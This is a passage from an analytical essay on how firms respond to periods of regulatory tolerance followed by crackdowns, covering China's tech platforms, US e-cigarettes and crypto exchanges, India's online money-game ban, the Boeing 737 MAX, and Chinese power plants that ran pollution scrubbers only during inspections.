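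Some people hoped the crackdown would help start-ups. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *China Comes For Its Tech Giants* (2021), Zhou Xiang, an investor at China Renaissance, predicted that antitrust rules would create more space for them. Venture capitalists had sometimes abandoned a deal because they feared one of the tech giants might enter the same business.

The best study of what happened, however, found that investment and the entry of new companies fell. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, summarises their research on 168 technology-related industries from 2020 to 2022. Large platforms such as Alibaba, Tencent and Didi had a significant presence in 41 of these before the guidelines of February 2021, and the other 127 served as a comparison group. After the guidelines, monthly investments in the 41 industries fell by 22.66% relative to the comparison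 group, and the entry of new companies fell by 17.37%. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding.

The method is called difference-in-differences. If E is the average outcome in the exposed industries and C the average in the comparison group, the estimated effect is

(E after − E before) − (C after − C before).

Suppose monthly deals fall from 100 to 60 in the exposed industries and from 100 to 80 in the others. Of the 40-deal fall in the exposed industries, the method attributes 20 to the guidelines and 20 to whatever was affecting both groups. This removes the influence of COVID policy and the property slump as long as they hit both groups equally.

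The lockdowns and the property slump may not have affected platforms and other firms equally. Platforms are concentrated in consumer services, and a lockdown that stops people taking taxis or eating out does more damage there than in factory software. The property slump made households poorer, which would also have hurt consumer businesses most. But people in lockdown shop online more, so the direction of the error is unclear. Results for 2021 alone would be more convincing than an average over the whole period, because the long lockdowns and the worst of the property slump came later.

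The comparison group is also a problem, because the government was steering money towards advanced manufacturing and chips in these years. If investors moved from shopping apps to industries in the comparison group, the gap between the groups would widen even if total investment stayed the same. Rong and colleagues argue that investors didn't simply move their money abroad, but that doesn't settle how much of it moved between industries within China.

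The starting date probably makes the estimate too small. SAMR had published the draft guidelines in November 2020 and opened the Alibaba case in December, so some investors must have reacted before the study's "after" period begins. The estimate also measures the effect of the whole crackdown rather than the guidelines alone, because Alibaba's fine, the Didi investigation and the tutoring policy all came after February 2021.

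*Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, published in Management Science, concludes that entrepreneurship weakened. An earlier version by Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023) concluded that competition had weakened. The published conclusion is closer to what the data show, because competition can increase without any new companies if existing ones enter each other's markets.

That is roughly what happened among China's largest platforms. Merchants no longer had to choose between Alibaba and its rivals, and Pinduoduo, a discount retailer, briefly overtook Alibaba in market value in late 2023. In the food delivery price war of 2025, the challenger to Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me was JD.com, another giant. Alibaba's position had weakened, but large companies still ran the industry. Zhang had warned in 2022 that the campaign had not dealt with the giants' hoards of consumer data or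 their habit of blocking each other's links and payment services, two of the main barriers to smaller rivals.

The crackdown caused only part of the technology companies' losses in market value, though commentators often blame it for all of them. The Hang Seng Tech Index lost about two-thirds of its value between its peak in February 2021 and its low in mid-March 2022. Over the same period the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in mainland China, fell by about 30%. COVID policy and the property slump affected both indexes, so as a rough estimate, a little over half of the technology companies' fall came from causes specific to them, including the crackdown and the threat of expulsion from American exchanges.

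Share price movements on single days are easier to interpret. Alibaba's American shares fell by 13% on the day SAMR announced its investigation, and New Oriental's fell by more than half when news of the tutoring policy leaked. No lockdown or property default can explain either fall. When SAMR fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in April 2021, the company's shares rose by more than 6% on the next trading day, apparently because investors found a known penalty less worrying than an open investigation.

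### What the companies changed

Companies were quickest to change what they said and gave away. Tencent promised about $7.7 billion for social and environmental projects. Its founder pledged another $2 billion in shares, and Meituan's founder gave shares worth $2.27 billion. Alibaba said it would spend billions of dollars to lower merchants' costs. Several companies hired more graduates while the government was worried about youth unemployment, and the video company Kuaishou ended a demanding overtime policy.

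This spending matched the government's priorities closely, but little of it would help a company detect or prevent harm. Zhang doubted at the time that the "voluntary" commitments would outlast the campaign. Donations are also a poor substitute for a control system because a company can stop giving as soon as scrutiny ends.

The shift from consumer apps to "hard" technology, meaning chips, cloud computing and artificial intelligence, has lasted longer. In February 2025, a week after Xi's meeting with business leaders, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Zhang argues that the crackdown gave the government leverage to push companies in this direction. But American export controls and the success of ChatGPT also gave them strong reasons to make the shift, and companies in countries without a crackdown made it too.

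Compliance work increased. SAMR required 34 companies to examine their own conduct and submit plans for correcting it, and it supervised Alibaba for three years. But a series of later cases suggests that many companies were no better able to prevent harm than before. 陈 (2026), in *市场监管总局“反内卷”半年报*, reports that in the first half of 2026 SAMR fined seven platforms a total of 3.597 billion yuan for letting food sellers without proper licences operate. The platforms included Meituan, JD.com, Pinduoduo and three Alibaba businesses. SAMR also fined the companies' legal representatives and food safety directors a total of 19.7 million yuan.

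Checking a restaurant's licence is among the most basic controls for a delivery platform. The failures came less than two years after Alibaba's supervision ended, and the guidance it received in 2021 had covered consumer protection. They show that a record fine and three years of supervision for one kind of conduct had not produced reliable controls over another. They do not prove that the companies' controls got worse after 2022, because closer inspection uncovers more failures.

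In 2021 SAMR punished Alibaba and Meituan for exclusive dealing, but this did not deter Trip.com, China's leading online travel agency. In July 2026 the regulator imposed penalties of 5.179 billion yuan on Trip.com for making hotels sign exclusive agreements and offer it the lowest price on the internet, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026).

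Huolala, a platform for booking freight trucks, is a better example. 陈 reports that it stopped using algorithms to push down drivers' rates, cut its average commission from about 11% to 9%, and refunded 120 million yuan in charges. SAMR had monitored how it carried out the changes, which is more consistent with continuing supervision than with a lasting effect from 2021.

### Has routine supervision replaced the cycle?

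Chinese officials say that regulation has become steadier since the crackdown. Xinhua describes a system in which regulators guide companies before violations occur, supervise them routinely as they operate, and punish violations afterwards. If that is right, we would expect regulators to respond to complaints sooner, give more notice of new rules, and keep working between campaigns.

Regulators now seem to respond to complaints sooner. JD.com had waited five years for an antitrust investigation of Alibaba. SAMR received complaints about Trip.com in 2025, opened a case in January 2026 and imposed a penalty in July.

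Companies also get more notice. Three agencies issued rules on platform pricing in December 2025 that took effect the following April. Regulators moved more slowly still on the food delivery price war, summoning the three main platforms in May and July 2025 and beginning a formal inquiry in January 2026. According to *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms* (Yin, 2026), the inquiry found that platforms had used their capital to seize market share and had pressed merchants to join subsidy schemes. In June SAMR published ten draft rules and allowed a month for comments. The draft would ban forced participation and sales below cost and require platforms to disclose their subsidies. *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为 征求意见稿出台* (戴, 2026) lists five existing laws as the draft's basis, so companies could have predicted most of it from those laws.

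This is gradual tightening rather than a crackdown, but the delay was expensive. Regulators had known about the price war for over a year before they proposed specific limits. 央视新闻's *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, says the three platforms spent an extra 156.8 billion yuan on marketing in the last nine months of 2025. Merchants bore part of the cost, and one restaurant received 1.25 yuan for dumplings priced at 18 yuan.

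The number of cases gives some support to the official view. 经济参考报's *“十五五”时期反垄断监管着力点明确* (2026), citing a SAMR press conference, reports 369 antitrust cases against companies between 2021 and 2025 and another 290 against government bodies that had restricted competition. The 175 cases that SAMR closed in 2021 appear to include both kinds. If so, it closed an average of 121 a year from 2022 to 2025, well below the 2021 peak but slightly above the figure of about 108 for 2020. However, the totals do not show how many of the later cases involved platforms, and part of the drop after 2021 came from SAMR finishing a backlog of old unreported mergers.

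Regulators still run campaigns. SAMR launched sixteen in the first half of 2026, most of them connected with "involution", the official term for competition so intense that nobody gains from it. In June, Beijing's market regulator summoned five shopping platforms a week before a big annual sale. Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026) lists the complaints, which included a "10 billion yuan subsidy" that Taobao advertised without confirming that it had spent the money. The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) reports that regulators opened investigations into a Meituan subsidiary and an Alibaba travel business in September, less than two months after the Trip.com penalty.

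These campaigns still follow signals from top leaders. The Politburo began to warn against involution in July 2024, and the agencies took up the theme much as they had taken up warnings about the expansion of capital in 2020. In 2022 a weak economy led the government to ease, but a company that expected the same leniency in 2026 would have been wrong. Consumption is weak again, yet enforcement is rising because leaders now regard price wars as part of the economic problem.

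SAMR's plans for 2026–2030 combine standing rules with enforcement campaigns. According to 中国新闻网's *市场监管总局：依法规制平台企业新型垄断行为* (2026), the agency intends to write rules that make penalties consistent for similar antitrust offences, and to grade competition risks so that it can monitor the most serious ones continuously. It also plans to run more special campaigns and publicise major cases to strengthen deterrence. The penalty rules would make enforcement easier to predict, but the choice of targets would still depend on priorities at the time.

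## Sudden enforcement after long tolerance in the United States and India

American and Indian companies can challenge their regulators more easily than Chinese platforms could, so they might get more warning of a crackdown or have a better chance of stopping one. Four industries in these countries went from lenient treatment to severe action: e-cigarettes, cryptocurrency exchanges and passenger aircraft in the United States, and online money games in India. Some of the companies had spent money early on safety or compliance, or had at least asked for rules, and their outcomes show roughly what they gained by it.

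### E-cigarettes and the moving deadline

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires companies to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling any tobacco product that was not on the market by February 2007. A company must show that its product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", which means weighing smokers who might switch to it against people who might take up nicotine because of it. When the FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes in 2016, none of the e-cigarettes on sale had permission. The agency chose not to enforce the requirement immediately and gave companies two years to apply.

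The deadline then moved four times. The FDA first added three months. In August 2017 it postponed the deadline to 2022 and let products stay on sale until it decided on them. Health groups sued, and in May 2019 a federal judge in Maryland cancelled the 2017 extension. Two months later the judge gave companies until May 2020, and the court eventually moved the deadline to 9 September 2020. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts most of this history from the perspective of health groups that are now suing the FDA again.

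By the time of the ruling, the share of American high-school students who had recently used an e-cigarette had risen from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2018. In September 2018 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, called teenage use an epidemic and gave Juul Labs, the market leader, and four other manufacturers 60 days to explain how they would stop it.

The dates cast doubt on the health groups' argument that the 2017 extension contributed to the rise. Under the earlier timetable, companies had until November 2018 to apply and could have kept selling for another year during the review, so the same products would have been in the shops in 2018 anyway. The extension may still have done harm by removing a reason for restraint, because a company about to ask for permission has to worry about how many teenagers use its product.

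There is better evidence that the extensions delayed preparation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland found in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019) that the industry had purposefully avoided the application process and had filed at "a shockingly low rate". The companies said they could not finish their applications without more formal guidance. The judge called this disingenuous, since the FDA had published draft guidance in May 2016, offered informal help, and authorised more than a thousand other tobacco products without the regulations the companies were waiting for. The judge had written in the earlier ruling that cancelled the extension that any hardship the companies faced from having to comply now was "of their own making" (quoted in Truth Initiative's *Federal Judge Rules FDA Acted Illegally in Delaying Required Review*, 2019).

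The companies had a somewhat better excuse than the judge acknowledged. For all but 12 of those thousand products, manufacturers had taken an easier route by showing that the product was much like one already sold in 2007, and e-cigarettes were too new for that. Small manufacturers also complained of too few accredited laboratories. But neither problem explains why the rich companies waited. They knew what the law required and could afford the work, and they had seen the deadline postponed twice.

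Juul applied for FDA authorisation in 2020, with more than 110 scientific studies, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Juul E-Cigarettes in Tobacco and Menthol Flavors*. In June 2022 the FDA rejected the application, saying some of the toxicology data were insufficient or conflicting, and ordered Juul's products off the market. An appeals court paused the order a day later. The FDA suspended it within two weeks, withdrew it in 2024, and authorised five Juul products in July 2025. The FDA cited new information that Juul had supplied after the agency told it what was missing, along with a two-year study of adults who switched from cigarettes. In August 2026 the FDA also authorised a newer device, the JUUL2.

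Juul's products therefore stayed on sale almost without a break, but the company lost most of its value. The tobacco company Altria had paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul in December 2018, but valued the stake at $250 million by the end of 2022. Juul had also agreed to pay more than $1 billion in settlements over addiction among young people, according to Harold Wimmer of the American Lung Association in Kentucky Health News's *FDA authorizes the sale of Juul's tobacco and menthol e-cigarettes*. The lawsuits and the loss of its fruit flavours probably hurt Juul at least as much as the FDA's order.

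Two of Juul's rivals got through the review sooner. R.J. Reynolds applied for its Vuse Solo in October 2019, well before the final deadline, and two years later received the first authorisation for any e-cigarette. NJOY, a much smaller company than Juul, got its first authorisation in April 2022. Altria then gave up its stake in Juul and bought NJOY for about $2.75 billion. Despite NJOY's authorisation, the US International Trade Commission banned imports of its main product in 2025 for infringing Juul's patents.

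Other companies ignored the law and sold their products anyway. In July 2025, only 39 e-cigarette products were legal in the United States, but shops sold thousands of others, many of them disposable devices from China. FDA's *2025 News and Events* lists a September seizure of illegal e-cigarettes worth $86.5 million as the largest ever.

The FDA then eased enforcement in May 2026, announcing that it would generally not act against unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches if the manufacturer had applied after 3 November 2021 and the application had passed an initial check. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids points out that this check involves no real scientific review. The policy rewards companies for applying but not for waiting for permission to sell, so a company that had kept its product off the market would have lost years of sales to rivals that broke the law and filed the paperwork.

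This case differs from the cycle because there was no single crackdown. The FDA threatened enforcement, a court set the deadline, and the agency then rejected applications over several years. Much of the tolerance was also official policy with published end dates, though these turned out to be unreliable.

### Crypto exchanges and the change of government

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires securities exchanges to register. Under a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case, a crypto token is a security if, roughly, people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. In July 2017 the SEC warned that some tokens met the test and that platforms trading them might have to register. Over the next five years it mostly pursued companies that issued tokens, along with a few small platforms, while Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange,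 kept growing. In 2021 the SEC cleared the paperwork for Coinbase to list its own shares, although such clearance does not mean that the agency approves of a company's business.

In July 2022 Coinbase formally asked the SEC to write rules for digital assets. That November FTX, a rival exchange based in the Bahamas, collapsed with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and American enforcement rose sharply. SEC staff warned Coinbase in March 2023 that they would recommend charges. The SEC sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, on 5 June 2023 and Coinbase the next day. NYU Law records the charges against Coinbase as operating an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency.

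The SEC could argue that its 2017 warning gave Coinbase nearly six years' notice. Coinbase could reply that the agency had never said which tokens were securities or explained how an exchange like Coinbase could register. According to Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift*, in March 2024 a judge granted part of Coinbase's motion to end the case, and in January 2025 the judge allowed an early appeal. Most of the SEC's claims survived the March 2024 ruling. But in January 2025 a different court ruled that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal to write rules.

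Neither court got to decide the main question. Donald Trump, who had promised during the 2024 campaign to end the crackdown on crypto, took office on 20 January 2025. The next day, the SEC set up a task force to develop rules. A month later, Coinbase announced that the agency's staff had agreed to drop the suit, and its chief legal officer told customers that this was "righting a major wrong" (Weiss and Schwartz, 2025). The SEC (2025) formally dismissed the case on 27 February, saying that dismissal would help it reform its approach to the industry and was not a judgement on the merits. Coinbase paid no fine. Reed Smith notes that the dismissal was with prejudice, so the SEC cannot bring the same case again.

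John Reed Stark, a former SEC enforcement official, told Salon (2025) that such a "radical turnabout" had never happened before. The agency was also moving to drop a fraud case against Justin Sun, a crypto entrepreneur who had invested millions in a business backed by Trump. Many lawyers had criticised the SEC's approach, which could explain a change of policy on registration without corruption, but this is a much weaker justification for dropping a fraud case.

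Companies that settled or complied early did worse than Coinbase. Kraken, another exchange, paid $30 million in February 2023 to settle charges over a service that paid interest-like rewards, and stopped offering it to Americans. The SEC sued Bittrex, a smaller exchange, which soon went bankrupt and agreed to pay $24 million. Prometheum, a New York start-up, followed the route the SEC recommended and in May 2023 became the first company approved as a special kind of broker for digital securities. It had barely begun doing business when the SEC changed course, which removed much of the advantage of being approved.

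Coinbase spent heavily on lawyers and gave tens of millions of dollars to a political fund that backed crypto-friendly candidates in 2024. The donations probably don't fully explain why the case ended, but political spending looks like a better investment for Coinbase than registration would have been.

Money-laundering rules, by contrast, clearly applied to exchanges, and breaking them remained expensive. Binance pleaded guilty to violating money-laundering and sanctions laws in November 2023 and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. New York's financial regulator had also caught Coinbase with weak controls, but that settlement cost $100 million, half of which Coinbase could spend on improving them. Binance's far larger size explains part of the gap. Still, work to meet requirements that nobody disputed seems to have kept its value through the change of government.

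The SEC case departs from the cycle in how enforcement eased. China eased when its economy weakened, under the same leaders who had ordered the crackdown. The SEC eased because voters had elected a new president, so a company trying to predict enforcement in 2023 would have had to predict the result of the next presidential election.

### India's ban on games that it had taxed

Indian companies built a large business on card games such as rummy and on fantasy cricket. Players pay to enter a contest, and the winners share a prize pool. Courts had long distinguished games of skill from gambling, and in 2019 the Bombay High Court ruled that success in the contests run by Dream11, the biggest fantasy sports company, depended mainly on skill. The government taxed the industry, and Nagaland, Sikkim and Meghalaya licensed online games of skill, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to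 the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*. By 2024 India's online gaming market was worth 232 billion rupees (about $2.8 billion), and transaction-based games made up 77% of it, according to *A New Era of Online Gaming Governance* (2026), published by the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

The companies had warnings that a ban might come. Tamil Nadu and Karnataka had tried to ban money games, and tax officials had been sending the companies enormous bills since 2022. But in April 2023 the central government had published a scheme under which industry bodies would certify acceptable money games. Although the government never approved any such body, a company reading the scheme would have expected regulation rather than prohibition.

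On 20 August 2025 the government introduced a bill to ban all online money games, whether they depended on skill or chance. Parliament passed it the next day, and the president signed it on 22 August. Anyone offering such a game faces up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees (about $115,000), or both. The law also bans advertising for the games and prohibits banks from processing payments for them.

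The government cited addiction, money laundering and suicides. The Press Information Bureau also gives an estimate that about 450 million people were affected and lost more than 200 billion rupees. That averages about 440 rupees ($5) each, so 450 million cannot be the number of people who were seriously harmed. A smaller group may have had ruinous losses, which would be a much stronger argument for the ban.

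The ban worked before it took legal effect. Dream11 and its main competitors stopped their money games immediately, according to Outlook Respawn, but the government did not bring the Act into force until 1 May 2026. Fazal (2026), in *Five months on, PROGA remains unnotified*, reported in January that it was still not in force. A company could hardly keep taking deposits when the government could choose the date from which its directors might face prison, and when banks had good reason to stop serving it before then.

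Flutter, the world's biggest online betting company and owner of the Indian subsidiary Junglee Games, wrote off $556 million and complained of a "sudden and unexpected change", according to Storyboard18. Fazal (2025) reports in *Flutter Entertainment cuts 350 jobs as company restructures post Online Gaming Act* that about 600 employees kept their jobs. Dream11 gave up its sponsorship of the national cricket team.

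Companies that had sought official approval gained little from it. The ban overrode state licences, so an operator that had obtained one in Nagaland had to close like everyone else. PZ Skill Games had asked the state of Maharashtra for permission before launching a platform, got no answer, and went to court in 2023. In May 2026, several weeks after the national ban had come into force, the Supreme Court told officials to decide within twelve weeks.

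The companies' tax bills are a better test because they concern past conduct. Until October 2023, companies generally paid 18% tax on the fee they kept from each game. Officials argued that the games were gambling and that the companies owed 28% of everything players staked. In May 2023 the Karnataka High Court rejected this argument in a case about Gameskraft, a rummy company. A law passed later that year set the tax at 28% of players' deposits, and the companies thought it applied only from then on. The Supreme Court of India held in *Directorate General of Goods and Services Tax Intelligence v. Gameskraft Technologies* (2026) that the new rules had merely clarified the old law and therefore also applied to earlier years.

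The judgment describes two companies that believed they were already in compliance. One said it had paid tax on its fees and had followed the new rules since 2023, but it still received a demand for 2017 to 2022. The other, Baazi Networks, which ran poker games, had failed to register for an earlier tax but later paid everything it owed, with interest and a penalty. It also received a new demand, and its directors faced personal penalties. These are the companies' own accounts, and Baazi's new demand concerned a different tax, but they suggest that settling an old problem earned little goodwill.

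The ruling did help the companies in one way. Suppose a player deposits 100 rupees and keeps betting the winnings until the stakes add up to 400. A 28% tax on stakes comes to 112 rupees, whereas the same tax on the deposit comes to 28. Officials cut three of the largest demands by 75% after recalculating them on deposits, according to *India Cuts GST Demands on Dream11, Gameskraft and Games24x7 by 75%* (Tupikova, 2026). Even so, Verdictum puts the original demand on Gameskraft at about 210 billion rupees and the company's revenue for the five-year period at about 46.5 billion. A quarter of that demand, about 52.5 billion rupees, would still exceed the revenue.

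The ban is in force, but the Supreme Court has not yet decided whether it is constitutional. Telangana Today's *Supreme Court to hear challenges against Online Gaming Act* (2026) reported on 5 August that the Court had agreed to a final hearing. The companies' position is weak because the Court upheld state bans in a separate judgment in May and held that a game played for stakes loses constitutional protection as a trade, however much skill it takes (Khanna, *All in*). *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions* (Tupikova, 2026) reported in October that the Court had refused to reconsider that judgment. One argument against the national ban may still hold, and may even be stronger now, because the Indian constitution leaves betting and gambling to the states. If these games are gambling, it is less clear that the national parliament could ban them.

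A crackdown on breaches leaves a firm something to fix, but a ban on its product does not, as China's tutoring companies also found. The government has not eased the ban because it has little to relax without changing the law.

### Boeing and the grounding of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Boeing ran its own unit for this work from 2009. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 supervised them. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 after delegating most of the certification plans to Boeing.

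The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any pilot action. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development and persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. When a sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and all 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the MAX the next day, most other countries soon followed, and the FAA did so on 13 March. American airlines could not fly the aircraft again until late 2020.

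Before the first crash, the FAA did not know how powerful MCAS had become, so its delegation was not tolerance of a known danger. The period between the crashes fits the definition of tolerance better. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It told pilots how to respond to a failure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

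The grounding cost Boeing far more than any fine. In January 2020 the company estimated the cost at more than $18 billion and reported its first annual loss in over two decades. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for deceiving the FAA. Of this, $243.6 million was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

Congress had passed a reform law the month before. It gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf, required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems, and limited the delegation of new safety features that the agency had not yet reviewed. Unlike most of the responses in these four cases, these changes were permanent and did not depend on an official's discretion.

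In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks and capped MAX production at 38 a month. The Justice Department then decided that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement with the department by failing to run a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal.

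Enforcement eased again in 2025. The Justice Department dropped its case against Boeing in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending, including $455 million for compliance, safety and quality. In September, the FAA again let Boeing approve some finished aircraft itself, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 a month.

No second company made the same aircraft under the same rules, so early and late investors cannot be compared directly. Airbus, Boeing's only large rival, delivered 863 aircraft in 2019 while Boeing delivered 380. But Airbus gained because its aircraft had not crashed, and its readiness for a crackdown mattered little.

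In 2017 Boeing's engineers found that a warning light, meant to show when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing planned to fix it in 2020 and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down anything new. If Southwest had bought 300 aircraft, the payment would have been $300 million, less than 2% of what the grounding cost. Requiring more training might also have lost Boeing orders to Airbus, but even several times $300 million would have been much less than the cost of the grounding.

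A safety grounding differs in purpose from the cycle of tolerance and crackdown. The FAA stopped the aircraft to prevent a third crash, and before letting them fly again it had to determine whether the repair worked. That gave Boeing a reasonably clear way out, which neither Coinbase in 2023 nor Dream11 in 2025 had.

### When early preparation paid

Early preparation seems to have helped most where officials judged each company or product separately. The FDA had to decide on e-cigarettes one at a time, so a company with better evidence than its rivals could get a different decision. Authorisation was also valuable, at least until the agency started tolerating unauthorised products again. The Washington Times (2025) noted that Juul and NJOY were the only companies that could legally sell menthol e-cigarettes in July 2025. India's parliament, by contrast, banned a whole category of games, so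 good records could not exempt a rummy company.

Companies that spend money on compliance before a regulator settles its standard also risk guessing wrong about what it will require. Juul ran more than a hundred studies and still failed at first on toxicology. Prometheum obtained an approval that soon mattered much less.

Spending on safety is less risky in this respect. If MCAS had compared two sensors from the beginning, as it does now, the crashes would have been much less likely whatever the FAA later required. Boeing had 1,500 people doing the regulator's work, but that much compliance capacity did not make up for a dangerous design.

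All of these comparisons are imperfect. Juul and NJOY both joined the industry's brief to the Maryland court in 2019, so neither clearly championed early review, and Juul's popularity with teenagers made its application harder to approve. Kraken and Coinbase faced charges over partly different services. In India, every company lost its main business, so only the tax cases can be compared. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that early preparation always helps, but not to estimate how often it does.

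### The problem with famous cases

These four cases, like that of China's platforms, are famous because tolerance ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. Suppose regulators are lenient with 200 industries and 10 later face a crackdown. The true rate is 5%, but someone who looks only at well-known crackdowns will find that every one followed a period of tolerance.

Crackdowns that are announced but never take effect are easy to overlook. For decades the FDA mostly did not apply its medical device rules to tests that laboratories design and run themselves. In 2024 it announced that it would end this policy in stages over four years. A federal court in Texas struck down the plan in March 2025, before the first stage took effect, and the tolerance continued. A laboratory that had rushed to comply would have wasted some of the money it spent.

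The selection also distorts the comparison between companies that prepared early and those that prepared late. If enough companies in an industry fix a problem early, there may be no scandal or crackdown, and so no case to study. That makes early preparation look less useful than it is. But some companies may have spent so much on preparing that they failed before enforcement began, and they are missing too. A fairer study would list every industry where an agency had announced it would not enforce a rule, then follow them all for at least ten years, including those where nothing happened.

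| | US e-cigarettes | US crypto exchanges | Indian money games | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient period | 2016–2020, by announced deferral | About 2017–2023 | Most of a decade, to August 2025 | Heavy delegation from 2009; known danger from late 2018 |
| What ended it | Teenage use and a court order | FTX's collapse and a tougher SEC | A new national law | Two crashes that killed 346 people |
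| Notice | Years, but the date kept moving | Disputed; a formal warning less than three months before the suit | Two days from bill to signature | Three days after the second crash |
| Main sanction | Refusal of permission to sell; Juul order of June 2022 | Lawsuits; $30 million from Kraken, nothing from Coinbase | Closure, with prison for offenders; separate tax demands | 20-month grounding costing over $18 billion; $2.5 billion settlement |
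| Easing | Juul authorised in 2025; wider tolerance from May 2026 | Coinbase suit dropped in February 2025 | None for the ban; three tax demands cut by 75% | Return to service in 2020; new limits in 2024, partly relaxed in 2025 |
| Early preparation | Helped to win permission, but illegal sellers also did well | Early settlement and registration paid badly; money-laundering controls paid better | Did not save any money-game business | No comparable firm; early repairs would have been far cheaper |
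| Departure from the cycle | Official deferral and no single crackdown | Easing followed an election | A ban on the product | A safety measure after deaths |

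## Whether changes made under a crackdown last

Chinese power plants cut their pollution when central government inspectors arrived in 2016 and 2017, but much of the improvement disappeared after the inspectors left. Few other crackdowns have such detailed data on what firms did before, during and afterwards. This case and research on policing help explain why firms keep some changes they make under pressure and drop others.

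### Power plants that already had the equipment

After several weeks of hazardous air in Beijing in 2013, China's leaders created teams to check how local governments enforced pollution rules. The teams visited every province over about two years, staying roughly a month in each. Their inspections led to punishments for more than 29,000 companies and almost 18,000 officials. Fines totaled 1.4 billion yuan ($224 million), or less than $8,000 per punished company, so a large power plant probably worried more about a forced shutdown.

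Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, studied 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. They measured sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that causes heart and lung disease, at the air monitor nearest each plant. In each round of inspections, they compared plants in inspected cities with plants in cities not being inspected, weighting the second group to match the first on traits including ownership, age and earlier pollution. The inspection teams went to every province regardless of its record and gave local governments little notice, so the inspected cities probably weren't about to become cleaner anyway.

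In the final estimates, published in 2023, sulphur dioxide near the plants was 25–52% lower during the inspections than in cities not yet inspected, and 54–62% of that reduction was reversed afterwards. Some of the improvement therefore remained. For example, if pollution fell from 100 to 60 and 58% of the drop was then reversed, it would end at about 83. The 2020 version estimated a fall of 25–27% and a complete return to the old level within 24 to 36 weeks.

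Studies of whole cities disagree about sulphur dioxide. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found no significant effect on the gas, while Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found a reduction that persisted after the inspections. City averages are a weaker guide to how a particular kind of firm responds because they mix power plants with many other sources. A monitor near a plant also picks up other sources, but in Henan province Karplus and Wu found that the monitor readings closely matched those from the plants' own smokestacks.

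An operator can't rebuild a plant in a month, but about 80% of the plants already had scrubbers, devices that remove nearly all the sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas when they work properly. Running a scrubber takes labour and energy, and by one estimate costs a quarter of a generator's profit margin. Karplus and Wu infer that operators ran their scrubbers for the inspectors and cut back afterwards.

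To check whether the plants had instead burned less coal, Karplus and Wu looked at nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with output, at plants without equipment to remove them. Their estimates imply that output fell by only 3–7% during inspections, far too little to explain the drop in sulphur dioxide. Output then ran 3–6% above its earlier level for nearly six months, as if the plants were catching up on lost production. The rebound in pollution also suggests that scrubber use explains the drop. Among private plants and those that answered to provincial or national government, pollution rose faster at plants with scrubbers than at plants without them.

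Running a scrubber is reversible compliance, since a plant can switch it off at almost no cost and saves money by doing so. The equipment is expensive and permanent, but the plant decides every day whether to run it. Suppose a scrubber costs 100,000 yuan a month to run. During an inspection, leaving it off carries an expected loss of 300,000 yuan a month, so the plant runs it. After the inspectors leave, the expected loss falls to 30,000 yuan a month and the plant turns it off. The purchase price affects neither decision because the plant has already paid it. If the scrubber cost only 20,000 yuan a month to run, the plant would keep it on after the inspectors left.

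In an earlier version of the study, Karplus and Wu (2019) considered three reasons why the plants had polluted too much. Managers might not have known that pollution mattered, might not have known how to reduce it, or might have had too little incentive to. If they had lacked know-how, pollution should have stayed low after the crackdown taught them. It rose again, so weak incentives are the more likely explanation. Plants that had drawn citizen complaints cleaned up more during the inspections but rebounded faster, so public pressure did not make the improvement last. The environment ministry received emissions data throughout, so it could have seen the rebound.

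### Why deterrence can outlast a crackdown

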